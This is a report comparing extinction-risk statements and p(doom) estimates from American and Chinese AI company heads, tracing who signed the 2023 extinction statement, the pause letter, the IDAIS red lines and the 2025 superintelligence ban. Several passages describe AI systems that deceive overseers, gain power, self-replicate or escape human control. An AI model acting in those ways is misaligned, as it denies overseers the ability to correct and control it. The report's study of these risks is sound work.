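# Extinction-risk statements and probability estimates from Chinese and American AI lab leaders

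## The people, the terms and what counts as a statement

Since 2023, the heads of several American AI companies have said publicly that AI could kill everyone, and a few have estimated the probability. The heads of Chinese AI companies, which train similar models, have almost never done so.

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. The statement put that risk on a level with nuclear war, as Royle reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026). Amodei later gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a figure that Axios repeated in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

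On 9 November 2026, Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Beijing company Zhipu, spoke at a forum in Changsha about the unsolved problems in developing general-purpose machine intelligence. *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能* (王, 何 and colleagues, 2026) lists the four he chose: long, open-ended tasks with no standard answer; software agents that divide up work like employees; AI that trains and improves itself; and safety governance. On safety governance, he wanted developers to advance superintelligence and "superalignment" (keeping such a system to human purposes) together, and to build ethics and law into a model's values. The article gives no probability and does not mention human extinction. It is a news summary, not a transcript, so Zhang may have said more than it reports.

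### Extinction, catastrophe and "doom"

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a world where billions of people are ruled by machines they cannot remove. Someone can therefore consistently think an existential catastrophe fairly likely and extinction rather unlikely.

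Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system, is a possible cause of either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, adds that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Loss of control would require three things: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency in those systems to do so, and people who deploy them where they have the access to do harm. The usual worry about the tendency is misalignment, meaning that a system behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend.

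How bad the result would be is a separate question. Bengio and colleagues found that some experts consider extinction plausible, while others dismiss it because they think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. In a slower version, called passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they are no longer in control.

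AI could cause human extinction without humans losing control of it. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes two broad routes to catastrophe. In one of them, humans stay in charge of the AI and use it as a weapon, for example to create a disease. A company head who warns about loss of control is not necessarily warning about extinction.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Neither has an agreed test, so two people can look at the same product and disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Most of the extinction argument concerns superintelligence, with AGI as the step before it, and much of the argument is conditional. For example, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board in September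 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that in that case "most people could die", as Axios reported. His forecast is conditional, refers to the possible death of most people rather than everyone, and includes no probability of extinction.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, taken from the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. Users of an online forum were writing it by 2009, and it reached the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. "Doom" has no agreed definition. Axios explained that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. An earlier Axios piece, *Behind the Curtain* (2025), used the term more narrowly to mean the probability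 that superintelligent AI destroys humanity.

Christiano's p(doom) depends heavily on which outcome counts as doom. In April 2023 he gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, 22% that AI systems would take over, 20% that most humans would die within those ten years from any cause, and 11% that most humans would die because of a takeover. Any of the four could be reported as his p(doom), though the figure usually attributed to him is 50%. By "most" he meant more than half, so even the 11% is not strictly a probability of extinction. He warned that all four were best guesses that changed from day to day.

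Comparing two such estimates requires knowing the event, the time span, and whether each speaker assumes that superintelligence gets built. Reporters sometimes fill in missing details themselves. When Royle quoted Amodei's 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly", she explained "the future" in parentheses as "our existence", which goes beyond the words she quoted.

### The companies and their heads

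A company head is the chief executive, or the founder in charge, of a company that trains large AI models. Fourteen companies matter most for the comparison.

| Company | Head | Country | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, co-founder | US | 2015 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, co-founder | US | 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, co-founder | UK (London), with a US owner, Google | 2010, as DeepMind |
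| xAI | Elon Musk, founder | US | March 2023 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, co-founder | US | 2004 |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, appointed 2014 | US | 1975 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | China | July 2023 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Zhang Peng, chief executive | China | 2019 |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, appointed 2023 | China | 1999 |
| Baidu | Robin Li, co-founder | China | 2000 |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, co-founder | China | 2023 |
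| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, co-founder | China | 2021 |
| ByteDance | Liang Rubo, appointed 2021 | China | 2012 |
| Tencent | Ma Huateng (Pony Ma), co-founder | China | 1998 |

Zhipu uses the name Z.ai in overseas markets, as China Daily noted in *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026). Among the Chinese leaders, Zhang's post was confirmed most recently, in November 2026, when 王 and colleagues gave his title. The other Chinese entries are based on who founded each company or took over its top job, so a leadership change in 2026 could have made one of them out of date.

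Founding dates affect how to read the list of people who signed the extinction statement of 30 May 2023. DeepSeek did not exist yet, so a missing signature from its head would mean nothing. Moonshot was a few months old at most. Musk had registered xAI but not announced it, and Alibaba had a different chief executive, Daniel Zhang, until September. Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance, Zhipu and MiniMax were already operating, so it is at least fair to ask why their heads did or did not sign.

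Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, both count as company heads. Hassabis answers to Pichai, but Google DeepMind began as a company, still has its own chief executive, and gets its own grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by an American non-profit.

It is harder to decide who counts as the head of Zhipu. TechNode, in *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), calls Tang Jie the founder and reports that he set out research plans in a letter to employees that July. The Turkish business outlet Ekonomim, in *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*, names Liu Debin (more often spelled Debing) as chairman. Only Zhang, the chief executive, counts as the head here. One could argue for including Tang, who evidently has a large say in what the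 company builds, but a rule that admitted every influential founder would also admit many in Silicon Valley.

Tang is instead a senior figure, which here means a chief scientist, co-founder, research head, board member or researcher who does not run the company. Company heads are a separate category because they have more power. They decide whether to train the next model, and they answer to investors, customers and regulators for what they say about it. When they say the product might kill everyone, they are talking about a decision they could make differently. A researcher at the same company has less influence over the outcome and speaks for fewer people.

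Estimates from people at the same lab can also mean different things. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios reported that figure alongside Amodei's 25%, but Amodei's quoted phrase mentions neither extinction nor a deadline. Treating both as "Anthropic's view" could easily suggest a 25% chance of extinction, which neither quotation supports.

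Academics also need to be counted separately from company heads because Chinese academics take an active part in international work on AI risk. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University are senior advisers to the report by Bengio and colleagues. Yi Zeng of Renmin University sits on the panel that awards the Future of Life Institute's grades. Counting them as industry leaders would shrink the contrast with America even if no Chinese company head had made a statement. Ya-Qin Zhang used to be president of Baidu, but he has been an academic for years, and this report classifies people by the role they held on the day of the statement.

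### Four grades of evidence

Statements about extinction need to be separated from statements about other AI risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists what AI leaders have said about extreme risk. Its entries for Amodei include a warning to Congress that AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two to three years, a warning that AI may eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and a blog post that called the Paris AI summit a "missed opportunity". These may all be good reasons to credit a company with candour, but readers cannot tell from such a list who has acknowledged a risk of extinction, because it also includes harms such as mass unemployment that do not directly kill anyone.

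A stated probability is the strongest grade of evidence because it shows how large the speaker thinks the risk is, whether 1% or 50%, and outsiders can hold the speaker to it. Its meaning still depends on what the speaker means by "doom", and it is better evidence of how seriously the speaker takes the danger than of the danger itself. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher who has himself put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who makes such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reported.

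The next kind of statement is a signature on a text that names extinction. Everyone who signs publicly accepts the same words, without relying on a reporter or translator. But a signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two could both sign the 2023 statement in good conscience. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed it alongside Altman and Amodei. Three years later she told Royle that the odds were "not zero" and that anything more exact would be guessing.

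Ibrahim's "not zero" rules out only one value, so it is not a stated probability either. It belongs in the third grade, the spoken acknowledgement of catastrophe, along with similar remarks in speeches, interviews and testimony. These remarks are in the speaker's own words, which is an advantage over a text that somebody else drafted, but they tend to be imprecise. A remark about AI "destroying" something may refer to people, civilisation or an industry, and a translation can make it stronger or weaker. The acknowledgement has to concern a catastrophe on the scale of humanity; a general remark that AI carries risks is not enough.

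A pledge about severe risks that does not mention extinction is the weakest grade. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, known as the Seoul commitments, in which companies voluntarily promised to publish a plan for managing severe risks. Usually the company makes the pledge, not its leader, and it can do so for the sake of its reputation, its customers or its relations with a regulator, without any fear of catastrophe. Companies also go back on pledges. In its July 2026 grading of nine companies, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their systems approached a red line. It advised all three of the Chinese companies it graded (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) to publish a full safety framework. A pledge is some evidence that a company recognises a category of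 risk, but very little evidence about whether the person in charge thinks AI could kill everyone.

Zhang Peng's speech in Changsha, as the reporters summarised it, reaches none of these grades. He said superintelligence needs to be aligned, which suggests he sees some danger if it isn't, but he named no catastrophe. He even listed self-improving AI among his goals, while Axios describes AI that improves itself faster than humans can understand or contain as the "nightmare scenario" for Americans worried about AI. The speech counts as silence on extinction, although Zhang said plenty about safety.

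## The 2023 statement on extinction risk and who signed it

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale dangers from AI, published its *Statement on AI Risk* online on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words. Its signers call for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority "alongside" other dangers to whole societies, with pandemics and nuclear war as the examples. The centre noted a week later in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that it had written the text itself.

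The centre kept the statement short because its director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted signatures from experts who disagreed about which dangers mattered and what to do about them. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of proposed remedies "dilutes the message". He also told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that people find small details to object to in a longer text. Meyer thought the lack of detail also suited the lab heads, because they could talk up the power of their technology without limiting their options. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also raised the suspicion that the statement was marketing.

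The statement went first to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, and then to several of the major AI labs, where some employees signed. The Center for AI Safety verified signers by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Hoax signatures are therefore unlikely, and there is no serious doubt that the Sam Altman listed is OpenAI's chief executive.

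Roose counted more than 350 signers on the day of release. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) listed about 375 the next day, 31 May, and about 690 by 4 October 2024.

### What a signer asserts

The sentence is a recommendation about what the world should do about a risk. It presupposes that the risk exists but gives no probability or date. It also doesn't specify a cause, so a signer may be worried about a system that escapes human control, people who use AI to make a disease, or both.

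A person can call a risk a priority without thinking it likely. About eight billion people are alive, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

The sentence also contains no request to stop building AI. A lab head can sign it and still approve a larger training run, and could even argue that the larger run helps to reduce the risk. The word "alongside" is similarly loose, since it groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three. The headline of the centre's press release went further and described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories signed only the sentence.

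At least one signer accepted even less than the wording suggests. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, complained about the press coverage within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had taken the statement to mean that AI was a risk like pandemics and nuclear war, serious but no reason to panic. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, called his post something like a retraction, but Schneier's name was still on the list in October 2024.

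Schneier probably misread the sentence, since it is about extinction. Hendrycks certainly meant more by it. He told Australia's ABC that "AI poses serious risks of human extinction" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). Still, if a careful reader could sign the statement and then deny any extinction risk, a signature alone is weak evidence of what the signatory believes. We can check the signatures of Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis against their speeches and interviews, but for most of the others we have only the signature.

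### Which lab leaders signed

The signatories are individuals, not companies. The table shows the senior signatories from each large Western developer, with their posts as listed on 4 October 2024. The centre does not seem to update those posts. Mustafa Suleyman, for instance, was still listed as chief executive of Inflection AI months after he moved to Microsoft.

| Company | Senior people on the list | Did the head sign? |
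|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive; Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist; Mira Murati, chief technology officer; John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, co-founders; Adam D'Angelo, board member | Yes |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president; Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, co-founders | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive; Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist; Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer | Yes |
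| Google | James Manyika, senior vice-president | No (Sundar Pichai) |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer | No (Satya Nadella) |
| xAI | Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, co-founders | No (Elon Musk) |
| Meta | None | No (Mark Zuckerberg) |
| Amazon | None | No (Andy Jassy) |

The winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index lists fewer signatories than the statement itself, with only Altman, D'Angelo and Zaremba for OpenAI and four of the six from Anthropic. Sutskever, Murati and Schulman had all left OpenAI by then. The statement's own list is the better source for which leaders of these labs signed in 2023.

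The chief executives of two smaller model developers, Suleyman and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, also signed, joining the heads of the three labs that most people in 2023 would have called the leaders. The heads of the big, older technology companies did not sign, even where their subordinates did, as the head of Google's AI lab did.

The centre mentioned Meta's absence in its press release. Roose reported that Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research and rejects the extinction argument, had not signed on the day of release. Meyer wrote that no one from Meta had signed. By October 2024 the list included two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, but neither ran anything important to this comparison. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers, found no signers from Amazon at release, and the October 2024 list has none either.

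Musk is the strangest omission. He had warned about AI for years, yet Meyer noticed on the first day that his name was missing, and it is also missing from the October 2024 list. None of the coverage explains why he did not sign. It cannot have been reluctance to alarm people, because he had signed a more demanding text two months earlier. Babuschkin and Wu, his co-founders at xAI, are on the October 2024 list but not on the list of 31 May 2023. They may have signed during the sixteen months between the two lists, or they may have signed at once and waited to be added, since the centre warns of a delay on its sign-up form.

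### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. The letter also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

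*Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reported Musk's signature a week later. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the letter. Altman said it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer pointed out that the 22-word statement is no more nuanced than the letter, although it omits the call for a pause.

The letter never uses the word "extinction", but it comes close when it asks whether people should build nonhuman minds that might "replace us" and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It is vaguer about the worst outcome than the statement, which names extinction outright, but it calls for a major sacrifice, whereas the statement calls for no particular action.

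The signatures matched the lab leaders' interests fairly closely. The three lab heads signed the extinction statement, which didn't affect their plans, but not the call for a six-month pause, which would have. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the same month the pause was proposed, so a halt on anything more powerful would have affected Altman's next product. Musk had only just registered xAI and had no model to pause, so a six-month halt at other labs would have been convenient for him. This doesn't show that either man was insincere. Altman could think that extinction is a real danger and that a six-month pause is a bad response to it, which is roughly what he said.

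People who sign a letter may not fully support its demands, even when those are explicit. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, signed the pause letter and then told a Senate hearing that he had taken it "spiritually not literally", as CIO Dive reported. The letter's central request was to pause the training of systems beyond GPT-4, and Marcus was not sure that anyone needed to do so. The letter had 31,810 signatures by August 2026, and we don't know how many other signers also didn't take it literally.

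### Signers with Chinese affiliations

The press release lists "AI professors from Chinese universities" among the notable signers, but no one from a Chinese company. The fuller list of 4 October 2024 has a few more people. The names below come from reading that list by eye, and they include anyone who works at a mainland Chinese university or institute or at a Chinese company, or who heads a foreign company's Chinese business. A Chinese surname alone does not count, because many signers who have one work at American universities. The page ends with a "Show More" button, so it may not have displayed every signer.

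| Signer | Post on the list | On the list of 31 May 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Professor and dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University | Yes |
| Yi Zeng | Professor and lab director, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes |
| Xianyuan Zhan | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University | Yes |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive, Concordia AI | Yes |
| Jianyi Zhang | Professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | No |
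| Hengjin Cai | Professor of computer science, Wuhan University | No |
| Hongwei Qin | Research director, SenseTime | No |
| Hongyi Zhang | Research scientist, ByteDance | No |
| Alvin Wang Graylin | China president, HTC | No |

None of the nine ran a company that trains large AI models. Tse is chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that advises on AI safety. Graylin ran the Chinese business of HTC, a Taiwanese maker of phones and virtual-reality headsets. Ya-Qin Zhang, the former president of Baidu, signed as a dean at Tsinghua.

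Qin, a research director at SenseTime, is the closest to a Chinese lab leader among the signers. SenseTime is best known for face recognition but also trains large models, and the position is senior in the sense used here. Hongyi Zhang is the only signer from any of the eight Chinese companies in the comparison. He was one of many researchers at ByteDance, which also employs researchers in the United States, so his entry does not establish that he worked in China.

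Bryan Druzin, a law professor, and the philosophers Nathaniel Sharadin and Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen also signed. All three taught at universities in Hong Kong, and none worked for an AI company.

The list of signers does not include Robin Li (Li Yanhong) of Baidu, Pony Ma (Ma Huateng) of Tencent, Zhang Peng of Zhipu, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Liang Rubo of ByteDance, Eddie Wu of Alibaba, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot or Yan Junjie of MiniMax. Daniel Zhang, who was running Alibaba when the statement came out, is also absent. A search for these names has to allow for variants, because Chinese executives often use an English first name abroad and English texts print Chinese names in either order. The list has three people called Zhang, all of them in the table, and one called Liang, a professor of information systems. The Future of Life Institute likewise recorded no signers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

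### How much the missing Chinese signatures show

The heads of three of the six Western companies in the comparison signed the statement, compared with none of the heads of the eight Chinese companies. A fairer count leaves out DeepSeek, which did not exist yet, and Moonshot and xAI, which were just getting started. The count is then three of five Western heads (treating Google DeepMind's own chief executive as its head) and none of six Chinese heads. The difference is real, but it concerns eleven people, and two of the five Western heads did not sign.

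The list of signatories also reflects how the statement spread. An American non-profit wrote the statement in English, and it circulated through the acquaintances of a small number of mostly Western researchers. An acquaintance of Hinton's was therefore much more likely to hear about it before its release than the chief executive of Tencent was. The October 2024 list includes more than 60 people from Google DeepMind alone, but only nine with any mainland Chinese affiliation.

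Robin Li and Pony Ma, the chief executive of Tencent, are not on the list, but there is no public record of whom the centre invited to sign. Each may have refused, ignored an email, or never received one.

An invitation was not strictly necessary, though. The centre's page has a form for anyone who wants to sign, and newspapers around the world covered the statement. The ByteDance and SenseTime researchers signed, as did the two xAI co-founders, whose company had not yet been announced when the statement appeared. Liang Wenfeng could have signed after founding DeepSeek, but it would have been a little odd, since chief executives don't usually seek out old open letters and a late signature would have brought him none of the attention that the first ones received.

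Fear of the Chinese government is another possible explanation, but the list of signatories only weakly supports it. Yi Zeng worked at a state research academy and signed at once, and the professors at Tsinghua and Wuhan teach at public universities, so state employees could evidently endorse an American statement about extinction in 2023. A company head with regulators to satisfy and a product to sell might still have thought it unwise, and would have had little to gain in China from signing a foreign text. Zhang Peng later signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, a much more demanding text, so his absence in 2023 is poor evidence of a settled objection.

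Hendrycks described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who until then had talked about their worries only in private. If he was right, the public silence of those Western leaders before May 2023 was poor evidence of what they thought, and it ended when someone offered them a sentence they could accept. No public record shows that anyone made a similar offer to the heads of Baidu, Tencent or ByteDance that spring.

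## Later signed statements and the Chinese company heads who signed them

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed a statement about catastrophic AI risk in March 2024, less than ten months after the extinction statement came out. In October 2025 he also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. None of the other seven Chinese company heads is known to have signed either text. A few senior figures at Chinese companies have signed similar statements, and several of the companies have made weaker pledges.

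The March 2024 statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), small meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists talk for a few days and then sign a joint text. Four academics convened the first one in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. No one who signed at Ditchley Park listed an AI company as their employer.

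### The Beijing red lines

Company executives joined the signers at the second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum held it in Beijing with the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed research institute, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which begins by saying that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It gives misuse and loss of control as the causes, and says both risks could grow greatly as AI approaches or passes human intelligence.

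They then propose five limits for every AI system:

- It should not copy itself, improve itself or create new systems of similar ability unless people explicitly approve and help.
- It should not act to gain undue power or influence.
- It should not give anyone substantial help to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- It should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
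- It should not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross any of the other four lines.

The signers of the Beijing text accept more about the danger, in most respects, than the signers of the 2023 sentence. They assert the risk outright, while the 2023 sentence only presupposes it, and they add a rough period and two causes. But they never use the word "extinction", and an existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. The word "may" also lets a signer think the chance is tiny. By signing, Zhang therefore acknowledged the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of humanity, which is a little weaker than signing a text about extinction.

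The signers also made demands that would have affected Zhipu. They wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the red lines. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

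None of this is binding, so Zhipu and ByteDance did not commit to any concrete safety measure, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* noted. The red lines also leave developers a lot of room. In Changsha, Zhang listed AI that trains and improves itself among his goals, and the Beijing text prohibits this only when it happens without human approval and assistance.

Zhang signed as head of Zhipu, and Li Hang signed as head of research at ByteDance. Concordia AI found their signatures notable because neither man had previously expressed major concerns about the risks of the most advanced AI. Tian Tian signed as chief executive of RealAI, a Beijing company that works on the security of AI systems. He does not count as a company head here because RealAI does not compete with Zhipu or OpenAI in training large general-purpose models. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any other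 large Western developer signed.

The venue probably had a lot to do with this. Zhipu and RealAI both grew out of Tsinghua, and two of the four academics who started the dialogues teach there. The 2023 statement had spread mainly among people who knew Western researchers, whereas Zhang and Tian heard the argument in Beijing from local colleagues.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. A Chinese company head could apparently endorse a text about existential risk without trouble, which counts against the idea that the government forbids it. The signatures are also less impressive for that reason, since agreeing with respected professors and a state-backed host takes little courage. The other chief executives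 heard about the text only after the scientists had settled it, so their absence from the list is poor evidence that they disagreed.

### Venice, Shanghai and London

Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor, signed the next statement, which the scientists agreed on in Venice in September 2024, but Zhang did not. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, also signed it.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that loss of control or malicious use could lead to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". It does not use the words "existential" or "extinction", and the quoted phrase could mean either extinction or a catastrophe that most people survive.

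The Venice proposals are stricter on developers than the Beijing ones. Before releasing a model above a certain level of ability, a company would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check such assurances. For the most capable models, governments could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the company trained the model any further. Tang thus endorsed rules under which outsiders could stop a training run at his own company. Like Zhang in Beijing, he did so as an individual, and Zhipu made no commitment.

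The scientists met again in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. In their statement on deception by AI systems, they wrote that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes a shift from the earlier dialogues, which had placed the risks mostly in the future. The Shanghai signers said that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

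One of the signers was Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, a Shanghai start-up that trains large models. Zhu is a senior figure but not a company head, since Jiang Daxin ran StepFun. According to an unofficial mirror of the IDAIS site, the fuller list in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also includes Tian Tian of RealAI and Bowman of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advises xAI, and the list gives xAI as one of his affiliations. The list includes nobody from Zhipu and no company head from either country.

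The fifth meeting took place in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and its statement is mostly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI to attack computer systems or make diseases. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text, which includes warnings of "mass casualties" and of millions of lives at stake. The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the future risks, and does not mention extinction.

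The university's English account, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), names Yao, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang as signers, along with other researchers it does not identify. It names no one from a company.

Zhang was therefore the only Chinese company head to sign a statement from the dialogues, in Beijing in March 2024. The dialogues moved away from existential risk, so a Chinese executive who signed only in London would have agreed to much less about human survival than Zhang did.

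### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. In a single sentence after a short preamble, the signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

Only the preamble, not the sentence itself, mentions extinction. It lists, in order, concerns that people have raised about superintelligence, from humans becoming economically obsolete, through losses of freedom and control and risks to national security, to "even potential human extinction". The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* treated the whole list as a warning from the signers.

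That reading goes a bit far. The preamble records that these concerns exist, and someone worried only about jobs or surveillance could sign the sentence below it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Hinton and Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, and they probably did not all have the same danger in mind.

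Signing this text is therefore weaker evidence of belief in extinction risk than signing the 2023 sentence, which is about extinction. But the 2025 signers want governments to forbid something that several AI companies openly say they are building, which is a far bigger request than calling a risk a priority, as the 2023 signers did.

None of the American company heads in the comparison signed the statement. In its Winter 2025 notes on the statement, the Future of Life Institute (2025) counted signatures from six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none from those companies' leadership. It found no signers at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, though its newsletter mentions at least one researcher from Meta, who may have left before the count. It listed Zhang Peng as the signer from Z.ai (Zhipu).

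This is the reverse of 2023. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis very probably chose not to sign, since they can hardly have missed a text that their own employees signed and newspapers around the world reported. Their absence is therefore better evidence about the Americans than the 2023 list was about the Chinese.

Their choice does not show that they had stopped worrying about extinction. A company head can think superintelligence might kill everyone and still oppose a prohibition, for instance because he expects less careful rivals to ignore it, and he also has a commercial reason to do so.

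### Zhang Peng's signature

The evidence that Zhang signed comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement. In its newsletter, the institute named him and Emad Mostaque, formerly of Stability AI, as two examples of AI company executives among almost 65,000 signers. It also recorded Zhang's signature in two editions of its AI Safety Index, but these are not independent confirmations because the institute runs the Index too.

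Open letters can attract hoax signatures. In March 2023 somebody added Xi Jinping's name to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and the institute had to remove it. The institute has not explained how it confirmed that this signature was Zhang's. By 2026 its website showed 134,015 signatures on the statement, more than anyone would check by hand, though an organiser has good reason to check a name it plans to publicise.

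Even so, Zhang's signature is probably genuine. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's company survey for the July 2026 Index, so he had an easy way to object if the institute had his name by mistake. That edition still listed him as a signer, and neither he nor the company is known to have denied it.

Zhang's reasons for signing have to be inferred from what he has said and done elsewhere, because no explanation is available. The institute's notes from July 2026 describe Zhipu's leaders as increasingly engaged with extreme risk, but the company's official communications don't mention it.

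On 30 September 2025, about three weeks before the statement came out, Zhang said that superintelligence was too vague an idea to put a date on, and that by 2030 AI might surpass humans only in some respects. The institute's preamble is about systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Zhang expected AI to be well short of that in 2030, so he could sign without giving up anything he planned to sell in the next few years, while a company head who expects to build superintelligence soon would give up much more.

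A worldwide prohibition might even have helped Zhipu. The United States had put the company on its export blacklist in January 2025, making it harder for Zhipu to buy advanced American chips. A ban on the most ambitious systems would set back the companies with the most computing power more than it would Zhipu. Signing suited Zhang's interests, as signing the pause letter had suited Musk's, but Zhang surely did not expect an open letter to stop OpenAI.

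Zhang's call in Changsha to advance superintelligence and superalignment together is harder to reconcile with his signature on the 2025 statement, under which development would wait until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. He might answer that alignment research is how scientists will come to agree, but he has not made that argument publicly. He may also have signed only to say that safety matters, as Gary Marcus did with the pause letter.

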